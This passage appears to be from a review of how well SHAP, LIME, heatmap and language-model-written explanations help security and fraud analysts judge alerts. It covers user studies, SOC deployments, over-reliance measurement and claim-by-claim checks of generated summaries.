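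Weerts and colleagues used an equivalence test in the income experiment, where SHAP made little difference. The participants were 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course. A random forest used five features from census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The "alerts" were the people it predicted to earn more than that.

Each student saw ten alerts twice, first with the features and the model's confidence score, then with SHAP values added. Across 978 pairs of answers, accuracy was 0.59 without SHAP and 0.61 with it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.35), and the two accuracies were equivalent within a margin of 0.05. The published test statistics imply a gain of about 1.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from roughly −0.7 to 3.2, which rules out a five-point gain but not a three-point one.

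This result is slightly weaker because Weerts and colleagues added the equivalence test after the main test and treated the 978 pairs as independent, although each student supplied up to ten. But the standard error would have to nearly double before the interval reached five points. A more serious concern is that SHAP always came second. Students may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, which would hide some of the benefit.

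The students also rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale for two separate sets of alerts. The averages were 4.81 with SHAP and 4.74 without, equivalent within half a point. In their written reflections, they mentioned the model's confidence score more often than anything except the features. When SHAP gave a counter-intuitive reason, they typically adjusted that score up or down in their heads. This is a sensible way to use an explanation, but it didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

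The main part of the experiment on pupils' mathematics results used a crossover design. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, saw all the information at once, with 13 features per record instead of five. Again there was no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort, and the time data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical model.

These results are much less informative than those on incomes. The estimated effect of SHAP on accuracy was 0.12 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.96. For someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of 42% to 80%. The experiment would probably have missed even a large benefit or harm from SHAP.

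Studies of students judging census and school data can show that adding SHAP values to a screen does not automatically improve decisions, even for people who know what the values mean. They can also expose a confusing display before it wastes analysts' time. But five features are easy to remember, so there was little for SHAP to highlight. An intrusion alert may have 80 features, and an analyst can follow up a reason by searching the logs. The income result is therefore good evidence against a general claim that SHAP helps people check alerts, but weak evidence about a particular SOC.

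### How correct does an explanation have to be?

In most experiments nobody knows how faithful the explanations are, so a poor result could come from bad explanations or from readers who can't use good ones. Baer and colleagues controlled faithfulness directly. They generated curves of 200 points, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated classifier labelled the curve A for a peak and B for a valley. A heatmap highlighted the region that determined the label, but didn't show which label applied.

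The researchers then shifted the highlighting so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region. They assigned each of 200 people with university degrees to one of the four levels. Each person predicted the classifier's label for 20 practice curves with feedback and 20 test curves without it. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average forward-simulation accuracy | Standard deviation | People who described the rule correctly |
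|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Participants were clearly less accurate when explanation correctness was 70% or 55% than when it was 100%. Lowering it from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because participants at 70% were already close to guessing. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right.

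The comparison between explanations that were 85% and 100% correct was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a fall in accuracy of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20, would matter. The observed change was −0.066, with a 95% interval from −0.148 to 0.017. They could not show that accuracy had fallen, nor rule out a fall of 0.10 or more, so the result does not show that an 85% correct explanation is good enough.

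The cause was an optimistic planning assumption. The researchers had expected a standard deviation of 0.173 in every group, which would have let them detect a fall of 0.086 with 80% power. The spread they found at 100% and 85% raised the smallest detectable fall to about 0.10. Detecting the observed fall of 0.066 would have taken around 126 people in each group instead of 51. A small pilot would have revealed the split between people who understood the task and people who didn't.

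Self-ratings were a poor guide to performance. When explanations were 55% correct, participants did barely better than guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when explanations were fully correct. Answers to the five rating questions correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with accuracy (at most 0.24, averaged over the groups). The correlation with accuracy was somewhat higher, between 0.28 and 0.43, when explanations were fully correct. A vendor who collects only ratings would therefore have trouble detecting unfaithful explanations.

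The study suggests that improving an explanation's faithfulness score may not help readers until the score is high enough. It doesn't give testers a threshold for SHAP or LIME, because the researchers measured correctness as overlap with one known region, which isn't on the same scale as a removal test or a faithfulness correlation. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a 55% correct heatmap is worse than none.

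### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with professionals doing their own job. Three fraud analysts reviewed 1,300 card payments to an online retailer, all of them hard for its fraud model to classify. They worked in three stages: with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the six features that an explainer ranked highest. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

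Amarasinghe and colleagues (AAAI 2024) repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts. They made it more realistic, used 500 transactions in every arm, and added two placebos, one showing random features and the other showing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2024: accuracy | 2024: dollar regret | 2024: seconds |
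|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

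In the 2021 study, the score seemed to make analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In the later study, the score made analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations gave no further benefit and slowed them down, by about 16 seconds per transaction with SHAP and about 14 with TreeInterpreter.

The two studies' statistical results conflict less than they seem to. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, attributed a significant gain in accuracy to the explainers. But Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any explainer and the score alone, and had planned their samples to detect differences of 15 points. So neither study established that explanations improved accuracy. The studies differ mainly on the effect of the score and on whether the explanations looked promising.

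The fraud rate explains part of the contrast. Jesus and colleagues selected transactions so that half were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real share among reviewed transactions, which was 15%. The analysts in the 2021 study caught only 25% to 36% of the fraud but approved most legitimate payments, so their accuracy would have been higher with less fraud in the sample. With the same published error rates and 15% fraud, their accuracy would be 77% with data alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 81% with explanations. The headline finding that analysts did best without the model's help would no longer hold.

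Accuracy is a poor measure at the realistic rate, though. An analyst who approved everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than in any arm of the later study, and would catch no fraud at all. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured the share of possible revenue that mistakes lost. With the costs they chose after consulting the analysts, and $v$ for a transaction's value, this percent dollar regret is

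$$\text{regret}=\frac{0.8\sum_{\text{blocked legitimate}}v\;+\;3\sum_{\text{missed fraud}}v}{4\sum_{\text{all legitimate}}v}$$

A legitimate sale counts for four times its value because the customer may return. Blocking it costs less than its full value because the customer may pay another way. Missing a fraud costs nearly four times as much as blocking a legitimate payment of the same size. In the later study, the score improved accuracy mostly by reducing wrongly blocked payments, which cost much less than missed frauds, so regret hardly changed. No difference in regret between arms was significant, even when the researchers tried other costs.

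If all transactions had the same value, the 2021 error rates at 15% fraud would give a regret of 11.6% for data alone, 13.8% with the score and 11.5% to 12.4% with explanations. The fraud rate and the choice of outcome therefore explain why data alone lost its advantage, but they don't explain the score's result, because the score would still come last in 2021. Analysts who expected about 15% fraud may have judged badly when half the cases were fraudulent, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, or the 200 transactions in that arm may have given a poor result by chance. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the two studies which was the cause.

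Letting analysts escalate a case to a senior colleague affected how much time the score saved. Jesus and colleagues let analysts only accept or decline. In the later study, each escalation added ten minutes, and the score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of transactions, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved per transaction. A SOC study without an escalate button would miss this kind of saving.

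The placebo arms make the negative result more convincing. Random features did about as well as the real explanations on both accuracy and regret, even though analysts reported less confidence and poorer information with the placebos. Real explanations raised analysts' confidence without improving their decisions. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with a real explanation.

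The later study also has weaknesses. The arms ran in a fixed order, with SHAP the first explanation and the placebos last, so analysts may have been slower with SHAP partly because it was unfamiliar. One analyst said they got faster once they stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another carefully checked each one. The retailer had only these three analysts, so the researchers could randomise transactions but not people.

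A realistic fraud rate also left only about 75 frauds in each arm. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38% to 41% with real explanations. A drop of that size would matter to a fraud team, but with so few frauds it could easily be chance, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that explanations were harmless. A tester can keep the realistic rate and collect far more cases, or include extra attacks and reweight the results. Including extra attacks reduces the number of cases needed but may change what analysts expect to see.

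### Where explanations helped

The strongest positive results come from tasks in which people inspect images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published beforehand. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. All saw a quality score from an AI system, and about half also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

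Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defects caught and the share of sound products approved, rose from 88.6% with scores alone to 96.3% with heatmaps. The 95% interval for the gain was 3.3 to 12.0 points. Workers with heatmaps caught 93% of defects instead of 82%, and took no longer. The experiment used real workers, a real task and a proper comparison group that saw only the scores, so its results are relevant outside the laboratory.

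In the other experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. With or without heatmaps, the radiologists caught 90.4% of lesions, so the gain came entirely from false alarms, which fell from about 32% to 23% of healthy X-rays. A SOC would value a similar improvement.

Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with people recruited online, who gained 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. The non-experts' results were a reasonable guide to the workers' in this case, perhaps because anyone can see a missing component once a heatmap marks it. A SHAP value for a source subnet gives the reader nothing similar to look at. An explanation that marks a suspicious line of code may be closer to a heatmap, since an analyst can read the line and judge it. However, even heatmaps do not always help. *Beyond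 AI advice* (2026) reanalysed a study of expert dermatologists and found that advice with an explanation was no better than advice alone.

Haag's average effect across all these kinds of task was small but positive, at 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). For feature attributions alone it was 0.11. If people's accuracy varies as much as Baer and colleagues had assumed, 0.09 is a gain of about 1.5 points. The effect was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. On this evidence, a typical explanation helps very little, though the average includes some tasks where explanations helped a lot and others where they did harm.

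*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a way to predict which tasks explanations might help with. The method estimates how much an explanation could improve decisions if people used it perfectly, given what they already know and the AI's prediction. In a reanalysis of earlier experiments, all three of the tested explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. Explanations helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained almost nothing that readers hadn't already worked out.

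Before paying for a full study, a security team can apply the same idea in a small pilot without explanations, listing the alerts that analysts get wrong. If the attributions for those alerts mostly repeat what the analysts had already noticed, a larger trial is unlikely to find a benefit. If the analysts keep overlooking something the attributions rank first, such as a regular connection interval, the explanations would give them information they missed. The pilot also provides the baseline accuracy and intraclass correlation for the sample-size calculation.

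## Testing explanations with working analysts

A controlled study can show whether an attribution helps people judge a fixed set of alerts, but it takes a test in a SOC to show whether analysts will open the attribution during a busy shift and still notice when the detector is wrong. Such tests are rare. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from production or the field. None of the SOC studies described below isolated the effect of an attribution on working analysts' accuracy.

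### What changes in a SOC

A SOC has few analysts and sees few true attacks. The two deployments described below involved 11 and six analysts. Ndichu and colleagues cite one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a SOC with the 3,832 alerts a day that Rastogi and colleagues cite would get about 21 such alerts in an eight-week trial. If analysts ignored 62% of them, as they do with alerts in general, they would review about eight, which is too few to compare missed attacks with and without attributions.

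The analysts' verdicts are also unreliable as ground truth. One analyst may close an alert as benign because the activity was harmless, and another because the firewall had already blocked the attack. A tester should therefore ask separately whether the activity was malicious and whether anyone needs to act. A second analyst can re-examine a sample of the alerts blind.

Time pressure is hard to reproduce outside a SOC, and its effect is hard to predict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites some research in which people relied more on automation when short of time and some in which they relied less. A test without time pressure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much analysts rely on a model at work.

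An analyst's role can also affect how useful an explanation is. In many SOCs, tier-1 analysts triage alerts, tier-2 analysts investigate those that look serious, and tier-3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and refine the detection rules. A triage analyst may have only seconds for an attribution that a threat hunter would study for an hour. Averaging the results of both groups could hide a benefit to one of them.

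### Four workable designs

| Design | Is the right answer known? | Are working conditions normal? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews on real alerts | Sometimes | No | Finding out how analysts read an attribution |
| Staggered introduction | Rarely | Yes | Comparing speed, use and escalation |
| Replay of closed cases | Usually | Partly | Comparing accuracy |
| Seeded alerts | Yes | Yes | Measuring missed attacks and over-reliance |

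In an interview, the tester shows the analyst an alert from the SOC's own queue and asks what they would check next. The tester then reveals the attribution and asks again. A changed answer is better evidence that the attribution affects the analyst's decisions than a favourable opinion is, although the change may be for the worse.

In a staggered introduction, a random half of the team gets attributions in week 5 and the rest in week 9, so the tester can compare the two halves over the four weeks in between. A before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effect of the attributions from the effect of anything else that changed in week 5, such as a new phishing campaign. The main weakness of a staggered introduction is that analysts hand over tickets and talk to each other, so the second half may learn from the first.

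For a replay, the tester picks closed cases in which later evidence settled what happened. The tester removes the old verdicts and notes, restores the information available at the time and adds the attribution to a random half of the cases. A replay can include many attacks and real detector mistakes, for which the explainer can produce genuine attributions. Analysts should not get cases they closed themselves.

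Seeding puts known cases into the live queue. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method for injecting synthetic attacks into a SOC. The tester then checks whether the analysts' reports name the right attacker and victim addresses and describe the stages of the attack correctly.

A tester can also deliberately give analysts wrong advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) calls this a reliance drill and compares it to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. The investigator chooses a mistake that is neither obvious nor trivial, assesses the risks, runs the drill, checks for harm and debriefs the participants. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked or start rejecting good advice. They have not yet tested the method.

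In a SOC, it's safer to attach a wrong "benign" verdict to a simulated attack than to a real one. Someone who knows which alerts are simulated should be on duty to stop analysts from isolating a working server in response to one, and to suspend the drill during a real incident.

### What to log

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) describe a SOC deployment in which the software recorded most of the data without interrupting anyone. They added code to record each time someone clicked on the explanation or hovered over it. The incident-tracking system already recorded who had viewed an alert, when, and whether anyone had promoted it to an "event" for deeper investigation. The researchers replaced usernames with aliases.

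*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recommends recording which explanations analysts viewed before they acted. The order matters because an analyst who opens an attribution after reaching a verdict may only want something to paste into the report. The log should also include the detector's verdict, the attribution as displayed, the analyst's final verdict and any later correction.

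A ticket can stay open overnight while nobody works on it, so the tester should record only the time analysts spend working on each alert. The tester should also record this time for alerts without explanations, so that the two can be compared.

### What analysts said about explanations

Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a SOC. Each saw a port-scan alert from a hand-written rule and a similar alert from a neural network. They saw the network's alert with no explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. For each explainer, a table listed the three highest-scoring features.

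The participants said the explanations gave them new insight. One said LIME and SHAP showed features "I never would have thought of checking". The participants did not find either type of alert faster to analyse. Many also wanted to know how the model worked overall, which Eriksson and Grov had expected only data scientists to need.

A new insight may be wrong. SHAP's top features included a rare protocol value and a time-to-live of 254. These may have been signs of a scan or artifacts of the public training dataset, and the researchers could not tell which from the interviews.

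Rastogi and colleagues had a larger sample of 248 survey responses and 24 interviews, across several countries and all three analyst tiers. Analysts said they would accept an AI system's output even if it was less accurate, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. During triage, they wanted a short reason and a next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions, and several wanted context about their own organisation instead, such as a user's role or similar past incidents.

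This seems to conflict with Eriksson and Grov's interviews, in which participants wanted more detail about the model. The setting may explain the difference, since someone discussing a single alert in an interview has time to be curious. Rastogi and colleagues recruited partly by asking participants to pass on the invitation, which favours well-connected people. Their curve relating trust to the amount of explanation comes from the researchers' coding of interview statements. Neither study measured whether explanations improved decisions.

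### Two deployments

Nyre-Yu and colleagues worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where 11 analysts took turns handling incidents. A classifier flagged malicious PDF files and macros, and a new tool showed the ten features with the largest SHAP values. They planned to compare analysts' decisions before and after the tool was introduced.

The researchers logged 2,834 alerts over the 36 days before a new explanation display replaced an older one and the 43 days after. Analysts promoted only 17 alerts to events, and the researchers based their comparison on these. Analysts opened the older display in two of the nine events before the change, and the new one in two of the eight afterwards. Events in which analysts opened an explanation stayed open for an average of 85 minutes before the change and 724 minutes after, but one of the two later events had stayed open for almost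 a day. The survey on trust got one reply.

The comparison had too few events to be reliable, and the tool's location was a further problem. Analysts made their decisions in the main incident dashboard, but the explanations were in a collapsible menu in another program. Some analysts missed the only day of training. The analysts already trusted the classifier as one source among many, and their normal work did not include checking its reasons. The result is good evidence that these analysts did not need the display for triage, but almost none about how reading SHAP values affects accuracy. A repeat study could at least record how often analysts open explanations for the thousands of alerts they dismiss.

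The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained the models. They were more interested, because their work includes finding wrong predictions and deciding which examples to add to the training data. They wanted a confidence score and suggested showing the total evidence for and against a malicious verdict, since the top ten features were only part of it. A useful test for this group would measure whether attributions help them find shortcuts the models have learned.

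*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the Companion, a language-model agent that investigates an alert and drafts the closing report. Two researchers who worked as analysts in a university SOC built it, and six experienced analysts used it on 108 live tickets between late April and the end of July 2026.

The analysts were selective about what they kept:

| Part of the Companion's draft | Tickets on which analysts kept it |
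|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 91% |
| Verdict | 67% |
| Recommended action | 69% |

A vendor who measured acceptance by how much text analysts reused would therefore greatly overstate their agreement with the verdicts. Analysts who disagreed with the Companion seldom questioned its verdict in the chat. They sent it a follow-up message on only 17 tickets and tried to influence its verdict on one. Instead, they usually kept the evidence and changed the conclusion. On 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and reported that none was needed.

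Many of the differences came from local knowledge. The Companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same type of network tunnel, which looks suspicious on its own but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

The Companion labelled seven tickets malicious that the analyst had labelled benign. Only one of these disagreements was a clear mistake by the Companion, which had treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's documentation as if it were on the machine. The other six were judgement calls, including four about attacks that the firewall had already blocked, from addresses with a clean reputation. Scoring the Companion against the analysts' verdicts would have counted all seven as errors.

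Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in its first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the sources it had consulted, and use grew to 105 tickets over the next nine weeks. The screenshots may have increased use because analysts could check them without repeating the search. This explanation fits what analysts told the researchers, but growing familiarity and a later change to the report layout may also have contributed.

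The study can't show whether explanations improved decisions. The Companion supplied evidence, a verdict and a finished report together, and none of these was an attribution for a detector's score. The study had no comparison group, analysts chose which tickets to use the Companion on, and the researchers were evaluating their own tool. The estimated time saving of 30% to 50% is based on analysts' memories of how long tickets used to take.

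The study also cannot rule out over-reliance. One analyst caught an invented web address by asking where it had come from, which Banstola and colleagues take as a sign of vigilance. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

### How to measure over-reliance

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting evidence against it. A test for this bias needs to include wrong outputs, and the tester has to report separately how often people accept wrong advice and right advice. Suppose a tester assembles 250 verdicts and makes sure that 50 are wrong. One group of analysts reviews them with only the detector's score, and a similar group also sees an attribution for each verdict.

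| Information shown | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 160 of 200 (80%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 195 of 250 (78%) |
| Score and attribution | 180 of 200 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 195 of 250 (78%) |

Overall accuracy is the same, but analysts with the attribution accept more than twice as many wrong verdicts. In live work, where the detector might be wrong only 5% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give an accuracy of 80% without the attribution and 87% with it. The attribution would look like an improvement even though analysts would catch 30% of the detector's mistakes instead of 70%. Whether the higher accuracy is worth the extra missed mistakes depends on their type. Accepting a wrong "malicious" verdict wastes time, while accepting a wrong "benign" verdict lets an attack through, so the tester should also count the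 two types separately.

Hunter and colleagues count someone as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, because some people would make the same mistake without advice. The test therefore needs the arm in which analysts see only the alert data. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the aid did not flag, so the test should include some attacks that raised no alert.

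*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in how much people rely on AI. In an online study, 2,784 people checked figures from company emissions tables, which were presented as an AI system's suggestions. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group accepted more wrong suggestions than the others but rejected fewer right ones, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). The study involved no explanations or security work. Still, a SOC that requires analysts to give a written reason for overruling the detector, but not for agreeing with it, may be encouraging over-reliance.

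The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment and notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. A rate measured in one SOC may therefore not apply to another. The report mentions reliance drills as a way for organisations to keep checking for automation bias. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. A SOC could repeat the comparison after a few months, including the group with no AI support, to see whether analysts' own skills have declined.

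Another approach is to record the analyst's verdict before and after showing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a proposal to measure automation bias by how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. Recording both verdicts shows which analysts changed their minds, but asking for the first one also changes their behaviour. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on an AI system when they have to decide first. If analysts don't normally decide first, the test will probably underestimate their over-reliance.

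### Two experiments with planted mistakes

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails reported by staff. The trial has the strongest design of the studies with working analysts, but Bono works for Microsoft. Ndichu and colleagues warn that figures from an earlier trial, in which Microsoft also evaluated its own product, are not interchangeable with peer-reviewed evidence.

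The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The first group worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. The second saw the agent's verdicts with short written explanations, and the emails it had labelled malicious came first in the queue. The third had the same order but didn't know it came from an AI system. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted one wrong "malicious" verdict and one wrong "benign" verdict in each queue, with explanations that did not obviously conflict with the emails.

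| Agent's verdict | Accepted by analysts who saw it | Same answer from analysts without the agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, right | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 |
| Benign, right | 86% | 65% | 21 |
| Benign, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 |

The agent's "benign" verdicts clearly influenced analysts, who correctly dismissed more harmless emails but also missed nearly half of the phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared. Its "malicious" verdicts made no significant difference, whether right or wrong, and Bono concludes that analysts were not simply accepting them. That conclusion is too strong. Each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −13 to 25 points.

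Bono also argues that analysts needn't review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. Skipping that review would save a lot of time, but every phishing email the agent wrongly cleared would get through. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of those emails.

Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent. About 83% of that gain came from removing the emails the agent had cleared, and 17% from knowing about the agent, including its verdicts and explanations. The explanations' share of that 17% is unknown because no group saw verdicts without them. The trial also doesn't show that the explanations caused the over-reliance. The verdicts alone may have been enough, or analysts may have relaxed because 19 of the 20 emails after the first five were harmless. The published acceptance rates leave out the group that saw the emails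 in the same order without the AI, which would have helped to separate the effect of the order.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, did separate the effect of explanations from that of verdicts, but their 57 participants had some experience of AI and were not SOC analysts. Each reviewed 20 alerts about attacks on drones, and the detector was wrong on six. One group saw only the detector's verdict. A second also had a dashboard with SHAP values and three other types of explanation, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same information.

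| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the detector's verdict when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but only to slightly above the 70% that people would have scored by accepting every verdict. People given explanations were also less likely to stand by a correct first answer. Each group had 19 people, and individuals differed widely, so the fall from 57% to 29% is borderline on its own, but the fall to 11% is clear.

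Acceptance rates can also be worked out from the averages, if each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict. People accepted about 70% of wrong verdicts with either the verdict alone or the dashboard, and 80% with the chatbot. They accepted 76% of right verdicts with the verdict alone and 93% with either type of explanation. On this measure, the dashboard helped without increasing over-reliance. A tester should publish both this measure and the one in the table, because they can differ. The one in the table covers only cases where people started with the right answer, which may be just one or two alerts per person.

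### Trust and preference against performance

Participants in the drone study rated the chatbot slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 and 3.90), trust (4.23 and 4.20) and understanding (3.78 and 3.68). Yet they were no more accurate with the chatbot and were more likely to abandon a correct answer. The ratings did not reflect this, perhaps partly because the chatbot's text was fluent.

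Stated preferences are just as hard to interpret. Analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that explanations mattered to them, while the analysts at Sandia rarely opened one. The two groups used different tools, but surveys of interest are a poor way to predict use. Analysts' willingness to accept a less accurate system if its explanations seem relevant is more worrying. The vendor's case-notes explainer always gives familiar reasons, so it would do well with such analysts whether or not the detector was right.

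Analysts' preferences are still useful for choosing what to test. Analysts know which screen they work on, how much they can read during triage and what they can check quickly. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. An attribution that names a new domain and links to its registration date may therefore be safer than one that shows only a number. If analysts prefer the linked version, the tester should include it in the next trial and reject it if analysts accept more wrong verdicts with it.

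## Testing explanations written by language models

Some products show the analyst a paragraph written by a language model instead of a table of attribution scores. The paragraph is easier to read, but the language model can make mistakes that no test of the explainer would find. How the language model produced the text determines what a tester should compare it with.

| Type of text | How it arises | What to check it against |
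|---|---|---|
| Attribution summary | A language model describes a detector's SHAP values | The attribution values |
| Investigation report | An agent searches the logs and writes up its findings | The log records and threat intelligence it cites |
| Self-explanation | A language model gives a verdict and its own reasons | How the verdict changes when the stated reason changes |

One text can combine several of these. For example, the Companion's drafts in the university SOC contained both evidence and the language model's verdict, so a tester would have to check the two separately. A text, like an attribution, can be plausible without being faithful, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

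### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose a language model receives the invented alert's score and contributions and writes:

> The detector scored this connection 0.82, mainly because the destination's domain is new. The regular connection interval and the use of port 8443 also raised the score. The signed parent process added to the suspicion. The destination address is on a list of known command-and-control servers.

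The tester splits the explanation into individual claims. For a claim about a feature, the tester compares the feature, the direction and any rank or value with the stored attribution. For any other claim, the tester looks for the record it came from.

| Claim | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score was 0.82 | 0.82 | Correct |
| The new domain contributed most | +0.25, the largest contribution | Correct |
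| The regular interval raised the score | +0.20 | Correct |
| Port 8443 raised the score | +0.15 | Correct |
| The signed parent process raised the score | −0.05 | Wrong direction |
| The address is on a list of known servers | No such feature and no record of a lookup | Unsupported |

Two of the six claims fail, but so do two of the four sentences, so an error rate means little without its unit.

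An unsupported claim may still be true, and the tester can look the address up. Even if the address is on a list, the claim doesn't explain the score, because the detector has no information about the address's reputation. The unsupported claim is also the more dangerous of the two mistakes, because an analyst who believes it might isolate the machine immediately. The other mistake gives the wrong direction for a contribution of only 0.05.

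The last step is to check for omissions. The summary omits the source subnet, which added 0.12, so correcting both mistakes would still leave the shortcut hidden. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system, measures coverage as the share of total SHAP weight that belongs to the features mentioned. That system's summaries reached 94%. The summary of the invented alert reaches 74% (0.65 out of 0.88), but this includes the signed parent process, which it describes with the wrong direction. Coverage is therefore only useful alongside a check on direction. A rule that the text must mention every contribution of at least 0.10 would have caught the missing subnet.

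### How attribution summaries go wrong

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, propose three similar checks that a program can run. The text must name only features that were supplied, give the correct direction for each, and mention the one with the largest contribution. They applied the checks to one loan application, for which a credit model predicted a 94% chance of default. The applicant wanted to borrow a full year's income, and the loan amount was by far the largest contribution. The language model's summary omitted the loan amount and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk.

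Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's own beliefs about credit overrode the numbers. That could explain the error about the venture loan but not the one about income, since a belief that high income is good would have given the right direction. The language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

The result shows that a restrictive prompt is not enough. The prompt listed a few features and asked the model to describe how they changed the risk. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a fraud system with similar controls, where the language model is restricted to the ten largest SHAP values and people review the system periodically. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking every text after the model writes it and using a fixed template if the text fails.

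He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested this kind of checking on 100 summaries from five datasets, each covering four features. A language model extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compared them with the SHAP table. About 30 summaries contained at least one error, but the researchers had chosen the worst of four sets, so a typical set would have fewer. Most errors were in the ranking, and about 4% of the directions were wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the summaries using a list of their errors, the number with errors fell from 30 to 6 and then to 3.

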